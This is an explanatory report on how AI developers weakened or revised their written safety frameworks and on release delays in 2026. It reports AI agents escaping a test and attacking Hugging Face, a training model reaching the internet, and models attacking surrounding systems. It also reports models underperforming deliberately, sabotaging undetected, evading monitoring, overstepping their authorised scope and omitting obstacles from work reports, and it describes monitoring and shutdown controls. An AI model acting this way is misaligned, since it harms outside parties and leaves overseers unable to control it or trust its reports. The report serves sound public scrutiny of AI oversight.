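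A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not address, 25% if it gives only sparse details, and 100% if it meets the criterion in an exemplary way. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any individual score.

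Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a demanding standard. But a company that copied its peers' best-scoring passage on every criterion would reach 51%, so the typical framework is much weaker than what companies have already been willing to write.

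Companies get credit for making a promise, even a poor one, so a company that sets a threshold far too high can score as well as one that sets it sensibly. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card and published one only later. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third in SaferAI's own assessment.

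All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. This makes backsliding hard to prove, because nobody can show that a company accepts more risk than before if it never said how much it accepted. The companies with the most specific promises are therefore the easiest to catch weakening them.

### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so the researchers could score the old and new versions in the same way. The table shows the main changes they found between xAI's texts of February and August 2025, and between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

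| Company | Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | Commits xAI to it | xAI "may" show outside testers or government agencies unredacted publications |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Immediately | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release | Lists misuse incidents, continued testing, monitoring statistics and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring", without details |
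| Google DeepMind | Safety cases | The company will update them | It may update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Oversight | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

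xAI could reply that its February text was only a draft. But the draft contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded them in cyber tests when it came out in July, and xAI's final version in August no longer had them. The final version does contain some numerical limits, according to the evidence tables in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They mainly concern how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, and xAI did not say which safeguards it would add if a model exceeded them.

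Google DeepMind's changes look smaller, but they make its promises harder to check. Readers could work out whether AI research was moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace, the earlier threshold. The new wording, "historical rates", lets the company choose the period, and choosing a recent period of rapid progress would make the threshold harder to reach. An employee or journalist could ask whether a named council had approved a release, but that is harder to check when the approver is an unnamed "function", which could be almost anyone. Version 3.0 also introduced the company's comparison with rivals' models.

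The same company still scored highest of the twelve for promising to check whether safeguards keep working after release, even though the new wording had cost it points. It was also the only one to cover all four of the risk areas SaferAI looked for, including harmful manipulation, so a single revision can widen a framework while loosening it.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly calibrated. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, they could not tell whether a change had one of these explanations or was a retreat. This limits what anyone can conclude about xAI's or Google DeepMind's actual safeguards. But outsiders also use the public text to object when a company does less than it promised, and vaguer text makes that harder even if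 nothing changes inside the company. Both revisions predate California's requirement to publish a justification for material changes.

### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 protections against theft of model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections.

The standard previously covered theft by any insider except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes any insider who has access to systems that process the model weights, or who can request such access for a limited time. The main list of people the standard must stop still includes employees, but a footnote limits this to employees without such access.

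Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) than through theft. The "relatively small number" of employees who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk, it reasoned. For models able to automate junior research work, it worried mainly that the AI itself might sabotage its work, which does not require theft either.

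Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Opus 4 came out. Anthropic had not said how many employees have this kind of access. He argued that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff if it applies to everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. The exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still lists organised cybercrime among the threats it must withstand.

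He also disputed Anthropic's reasons, arguing that a model stolen for its commercial value could then spread to people who want weapons. He added that a model able to do a junior researcher's work could greatly speed up a less careful developer who got hold of it. Anthropic's own policy gives this second objection some support, since it required ASL-3 security for models with that ability, which would have made little sense if stealing them barely mattered.

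The timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security ready once it could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If its measures met only the new standard, it may have been in breach until it changed the rule. Greenblatt also listed innocent possibilities, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or a late security review that found a problem Anthropic then contained. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

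A defender of the change can argue that companies understand a risk best just before they have to deal with it, so honest corrections will often come late. Greenblatt accepted that this can happen but thought it should be the exception. Outsiders can press for improvements to a policy only if they have time to read it before it applies. He also credited Anthropic with publishing the change alongside an explanation and a redline, considered most other companies' policies worse, and did not think the immediate danger from Opus 4 was large.

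### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models' persuasion, cyber, weapons and autonomy risks on four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI could not release a model that remained at High after mitigation. For persuasion, High meant roughly the ability to change opinion across a whole country. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, removed persuasion and does not list it under either the "tracked" categories, which can hold up a release, or the "research" categories, which OpenAI monitors.

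OpenAI argued that persuasion mostly called for a response from society and work elsewhere in the company. Its new framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Of these conditions, persuasion is most likely to fail the last, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can counter it. But Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI did not explain why the categories it left out don't meet its criteria. Critics doubted that harm from persuasion is always reversible, because people convinced by a model may see no reason to change their minds back.

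Other companies and regulators drew the opposite conclusion. Google DeepMind has a provisional threshold for harmful manipulation, and the EU Code requires its signatories to assess the risk. OpenAI still disrupts malicious uses of its models and publishes reports on them. This may catch a propaganda campaign already running, but it does not set a level of ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

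Among other changes in the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication to the research categories and cut the four levels to two, but it also clarified and strengthened its biological and chemical thresholds. The first version included a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, but SaferAI found no such effort in version 2. OpenAI listed its changes in an appendix, but one critic who compared the two versions called the list incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it. An incomplete list can mislead readers more than no list, because those who trust it have no reason to compare the versions themselves.

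OpenAI published the new version just before it released its reasoning model o3. Under the old rules, o3's persuasion score could have blocked its release only if the score was still High or Critical after mitigation, so the timing does not prove that OpenAI removed the persuasion category to get o3 released.

### A rule that users can now switch off

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It contains safety rules but no capability thresholds, and OpenAI revises it often. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and even a hint from the context can override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

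On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, CNA reported. thezvi compared the old and new versions and highlighted a changelog line: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." That principle had previously been a root-level rule.

A side effect is any change an agent makes that its task did not call for, such as deleting a folder of family photographs when a user asks it to free up space on a computer. Under the rule, the agent should avoid side effects where it can and tell the user about any it causes. Users previously could not waive the duty to report, but they can now tell the agent to get on with the job and not report back.

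The change may make little practical difference. thezvi reported a response from Anthropic's Claude Opus model that there was no functional change, given what users could already do. A chatbot's response is weak evidence, but the argument makes sense for the photographs, since the user could have told the agent to delete them. It is less convincing when the side effects affect someone else. If an agent overloads another company's website while collecting prices, the user cannot consent on that company's behalf, although other rules against causing harm may apply.

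OpenAI also added a stricter root-level rule that a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test or simulation, unless it is explicitly told otherwise. This is a sensible precaution, given that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI also told its models not to delegate forbidden tasks to get around restrictions, and added a section on supporting human oversight and shutdown.

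The demotion of the side effects rule was easy to find in the changelog. The changelog was less helpful about the removal of two sections that had asked the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI described as deleting "style guidance". thezvi considered those sections substantive. An earlier entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on the Model Spec update of 18 August 2026, lists several changes followed by "a few other small changes and copy edits". Changing only a word or two can move a rule from one level to another, so readers cannot safely assume that a small edit has a small effect.

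OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new text. Comparing the two versions therefore shows how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but determining whether their behaviour has changed would require testing old and new models.

### Expert grades and the pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's Index covers a wider range of safety practices than SaferAI's study but in less detail. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

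The Index's main finding on written commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". One of them thought Anthropic's retreat in version 3.0 of its policy had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The evidence is stronger for some of the four companies than for others. Anthropic announced that it was ending its commitment. The report says that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pledges and that Meta has backslid, but gives few details in its findings. The report includes OpenAI because of the company's competitor clause. The Future of Life Institute's evidence tables still list halting development among OpenAI's responses to a Critical capability, so "weakened" fits OpenAI better than "voided".

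The institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently spoken in favour of being able to slow down or pause. Their support depends on several companies in several countries stopping together under terms they can verify. Unlike a promise to pause alone, a joint pause requires other companies' agreement, so a company can endorse one for years without ever having to stop.

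The Index also records improvements. Five companies now have fuller safety frameworks, which they published or updated as legal deadlines approached. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it described its risks and threat models in more detail. The reviewers also welcomed its new attention to loss of control. The institute credited Google DeepMind with covering manipulation, misaligned models and its internal use of AI, and OpenAI with strong external testing. So some companies that weakened their pause pledges improved other parts of their frameworks.

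Expert grades measure such changes only roughly. Each reviewer graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades without publishing the individual ones. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the table and a C+ in the text, so readers cannot tell whether its grade fell from the C+ it had in the previous edition. The ranking also depends on what the graders count. SaferAI, which looked only at written frameworks, put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index put Google DeepMind well ahead.

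As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release model weights so that customers can add their own safeguards. The Index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's study, because it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for safety frameworks, although the panel did its own grading.

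Companies also revise their frameworks faster than outsiders can grade them. The Index assessed version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had published version 3.3 eight days before its cut-off. Version 3.4 followed in July. SaferAI's study had assessed version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced before the study came out.

### Telling learning from weakening

An outsider who finds a changed commitment should first check whether the new text requires less of the company in any situation. If it doesn't, the change is a clarification or an improvement. If it does, five questions help to decide whether the company has learned something or is merely making life easier for itself:

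1. **What reason did the company give?** A good reason identifies a mistake in the old rule. A statement that the new text better reflects the company's thinking does not.
2. **What evidence supports it?** The evidence should be new. If the company could have made the same argument when it adopted the rule, it needs to explain why it didn't.
3. **How close was the change to a release?** A company that relaxes a rule days before the rule would first apply has the strongest motive to do so, and critics have the least time to respond.
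4. **What replaced the old measure?** The replacement should deal with the same danger and should bind the company at least as firmly.
5. **Is there a redline?** With one, readers can find every change. A summary contains only the changes that the company chose to mention.

| Question | Anthropic's ASL-3 security, May 2025 | OpenAI and persuasion, April 2025 | OpenAI's side effects rule, October 2026 |
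|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Specific: jailbreaks are a likelier route than theft | General: society and other teams can deal with it | None in the changelog entry |
| New evidence | None in the changelog, and no number of excluded staff | No explanation of which criterion persuasion fails | None in the changelog entry |
| Timing | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Just before o3 | Not tied to one model |
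| Replacement | None for the excluded insiders | Action against misuse, but no threshold | A new root-level rule on a related danger |
| Redline | Yes | A list of changes, reportedly incomplete | A changelog, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is still online for comparison |

By this test, Anthropic weakened its security standard. It was open about the change, and its argument about jailbreaks may well be right for biological weapons. But the argument does not depend on anything discovered in the spring of 2025, so Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard the previous October. A change this late needed better support, such as the number of employees it excluded and an outside auditor's confirmation that Anthropic had met the old standard until then.

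OpenAI's removal of persuasion is a clearer case because the company gave up a threshold that could have stopped a release and put nothing equivalent in its place. It may have been right that propaganda does not belong in a framework for sudden catastrophes. It could have supported that view by stating which of its criteria persuasion fails and what evidence would lead it to restore the category.

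The change to the side effects rule is hard to classify because OpenAI loosened one rule and tightened another, and the two deal with different situations. Researchers could measure how much the loosening matters by giving models trained on each version the same tasks, telling them to ignore side effects, and counting how often they harm someone other than the user.

Companies can learn to do well on some of these questions without becoming any safer, because a plausible reason and a tidy redline are easy to produce. It is harder to produce new evidence on demand or to make the change well before the next release. Under a compulsory 30-day waiting period, a company could not weaken a standard just in time for a release. Claude Opus 4, for example, would have had to meet the old security standard at launch or come out three weeks later.

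## Did company rules hold when they delayed releases in 2026?

OpenAI's written rules probably delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. That delay is the best evidence so far that a voluntary framework can bind a company even when following it is expensive. The other delays of 2026 are weaker evidence, because no published rule clearly required them and several came after a safety failure.

### What OpenAI's framework required for Astra

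Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified the standards that the model's safeguards and security must meet. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

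On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

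OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards even for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical, so OpenAI could not wait for a final assessment before adding them. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra. The company could argue that its new controls met the required standard, but it described them only in outline, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

Test results prompted the decision. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but the recent attack may have made the company more willing to act on uncertain results.

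### The summer training pause

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and the early results for Astra. Immediately after the attack, the company had stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

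The framework did not clearly require this pause, so OpenAI had to improvise. For models with High cyber capability, the framework calls for protection against misaligned behaviour in "large-scale internal deployment", which does not obviously include a test in a research cluster. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

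OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

### Astra's restricted release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI therefore never had to say publicly that a model was definitely Critical while its safeguards still fell short. The timing may just reflect how long the tests took, but it means the clause on halting development has not had a clear public test.

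Some of the evidence for the safeguards was strong. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

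OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI disclosed this on 3 September, when it released the model, and said Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks. If an action was flagged, ChatGPT users might have to review it before the model continued, while a task run through the API would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The framework required adequate safeguards, but OpenAI chose which ones to use.

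Astra came out 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's posts don't include the originally planned release date, so the delay could have been longer or shorter than 27 days. They also don't include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether leadership followed it.

### The September breach and GPT-6.1 Astra

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff had 30 minutes to conclusively dismiss an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, a research model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

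But the run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the run had not stopped automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff failed to follow a rule introduced about a month earlier.

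OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free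 Press Journal) could not identify which ones.

OpenAI had in effect applied a non-regression rule, although its framework contains none. The framework's test is whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Jain did not claim in the published comments that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed that test. The decision seems to have gone beyond the framework's requirements, and it is unclear who at the company made it.

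The decision to scrap the release was embarrassing because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI lost less than it would have by abandoning a whole generation of models. It had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before and promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. After finding that the new model resisted jailbreaks less well, OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals, which thezvi describes as a partial fix.

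The omissions resemble one of the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. They may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted them in exchange for other improvements. Results for both models on the same tests would show whether OpenAI applied the same standard to each.

### Anthropic's pauses

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it could still choose to, and in August it paused some training and outside testing. By then, it had disclosed that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, The Free Press Journal reported.

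Anthropic said its six-week postponement of training in November was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, it is the clearest example of a company delaying its work without a recent failure. The policy may still have played a part, because it can require delays once the company passes the automated research threshold, which Anthropic declared it had met that month.

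| Decision | Did a published policy require it? | What prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer | Not clearly | The Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra |
| OpenAI's pause of some Astra work, 7 August | Yes, at least in part | Internal tests |
| Astra's restricted release, 3 September | It required adequate safeguards, but not these specific limits | The Critical finding |
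| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | Not clearly | A model reaching the internet |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Apparently not | Worse results on internal tests |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, November | Possibly, under its conditional commitments | Higher safety standards, not an incident, according to Anthropic |

Both companies made these decisions themselves. If Anthropic had gone ahead with training in November, critics would have had no clear commitment to hold it to.

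### One model with different safeguards

A developer can train one set of weights and offer the model to different users with different filters, permissions or refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are an example.

OpenAI varies Astra's safeguards by user. Accounts it considers risky get a model that refuses a wider range of cyber requests, ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and approved security specialists can do more advanced work. A test of one configuration may therefore not apply to another. OpenAI measured some of Astra's published cyber scores with specialist access, so those scores reflect more capability than an ordinary user could get from the model.

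OpenAI planned from the start to give specialists wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security teams need a capable model to find flaws before attackers do. The company acknowledged that its safeguards at launch would be more restrictive than it ultimately intended. Business Today reported that OpenAI had previously loosened restrictions on another model, GPT-5.6-cyber, for trusted researchers.

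A successful trial is not enough to justify wider access. In a hypothetical trial, a developer gives 200 carefully checked specialists a model without its cyber filter, and none misuses it. When a trial of n people produces no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 people. If the developer then admits 20,000 people and the true rate is that high, about 300 of them will misuse the model. The rate could be even higher if the developer checks the larger group less thoroughly.

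The developer should therefore also test whether impostors can pass its identity checks, whether attackers can take over an approved account, and how quickly it can detect misuse and withdraw access. It should measure how many flaws defenders fix because of the model, since fixing flaws is the reason for giving them access. All these tests should use the less restricted version.

Wider access removes a mitigation for each newly approved user, even if the filter stays in place for everyone else. The developer relies instead on a judgement that the user is trustworthy. OpenAI's framework accepts such "trust-based access" as a safeguard, although a large enough change in access would call for a new assessment. Replacing the filter this way would break a rule that requires keeping the same measures, but a rule that requires the same measured level of protection would allow it if the checks on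 users worked as well as the filter.

### What became of the framework rewrite

When OpenAI published version 2 of the framework in April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, but released Astra, its first Critical model, 16 days later under the old version. This broke no firm promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but the company had to judge Astra without the more detailed rules it had thought it would need.

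OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. In November, it classified GPT-6.2 Astra using the existing High and Critical levels. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under the EU's AI Act, says the company will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

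OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on capability, which a company could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, InfoCom reports. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits, so it cannot yet replace a company's own framework.

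### Emergency measures that became permanent

Many of the summer's precautions outlasted the pauses. The table compares them with the arrangements OpenAI described in November.

| Subject | Emergency response | Arrangement in November |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in training | OpenAI stopped higher-risk work and approved exceptions individually | No live internet access when training frontier models |
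| Monitoring | Required for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as Sol, and for all tool use by Astra | Covers all internal deployments with tools and most external ones |
| Stopping a dangerous run | Staff expected to decide within 30 minutes | A central system, Control Room, can stop output within 35 seconds of an instruction |
| Evidence before work begins | Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training | Safety reviews between stages, and an approved safety case for research in which models act as agents |
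| Large training runs | On hold until the company met new requirements | No standing pause |

Control Room addresses the September failure by requiring the software that runs a model to get permission before producing output, so a research program cannot ignore an order to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). But a person or a monitoring system still has to decide to stop the run, so a fast shutdown alone would not have resolved the confusion in September.

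OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This is good evidence that the new monitoring could have prevented the attack if staff had acted on the alert.

These arrangements are more durable than a temporary pause because they are part of the company's systems and procedures, but they would be more secure if the framework explicitly required them. OpenAI wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model can move to the next stage. That leaves open which decisions the group must see.

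### Restraint by choice

Supporters of company discretion can point to much in these events. OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs, and it withheld a model that its published rules apparently allowed it to release. According to InfoCom, the company said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had not known whether other developers applied comparable standards. A company that followed only its written rules might have done less, because those rules did not clearly cover the failures in July and September.

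Critics can answer that the most drastic pauses came after OpenAI had lost control of its models. In November, California sued the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegations are true, the company's restraint may not have been enough. Because OpenAI's rules do not require the extra precautions, it can also drop them later.

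The critics have the stronger argument about future releases. OpenAI decided when to start and end its pauses, and no outsider had to agree that training was safe to resume. It has since given four outside organisations access to its internal work, and one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run. This access would make it practical for OpenAI to bind itself more firmly by promising not to restart a paused run until an outside evaluator had confirmed that the new safeguards worked.
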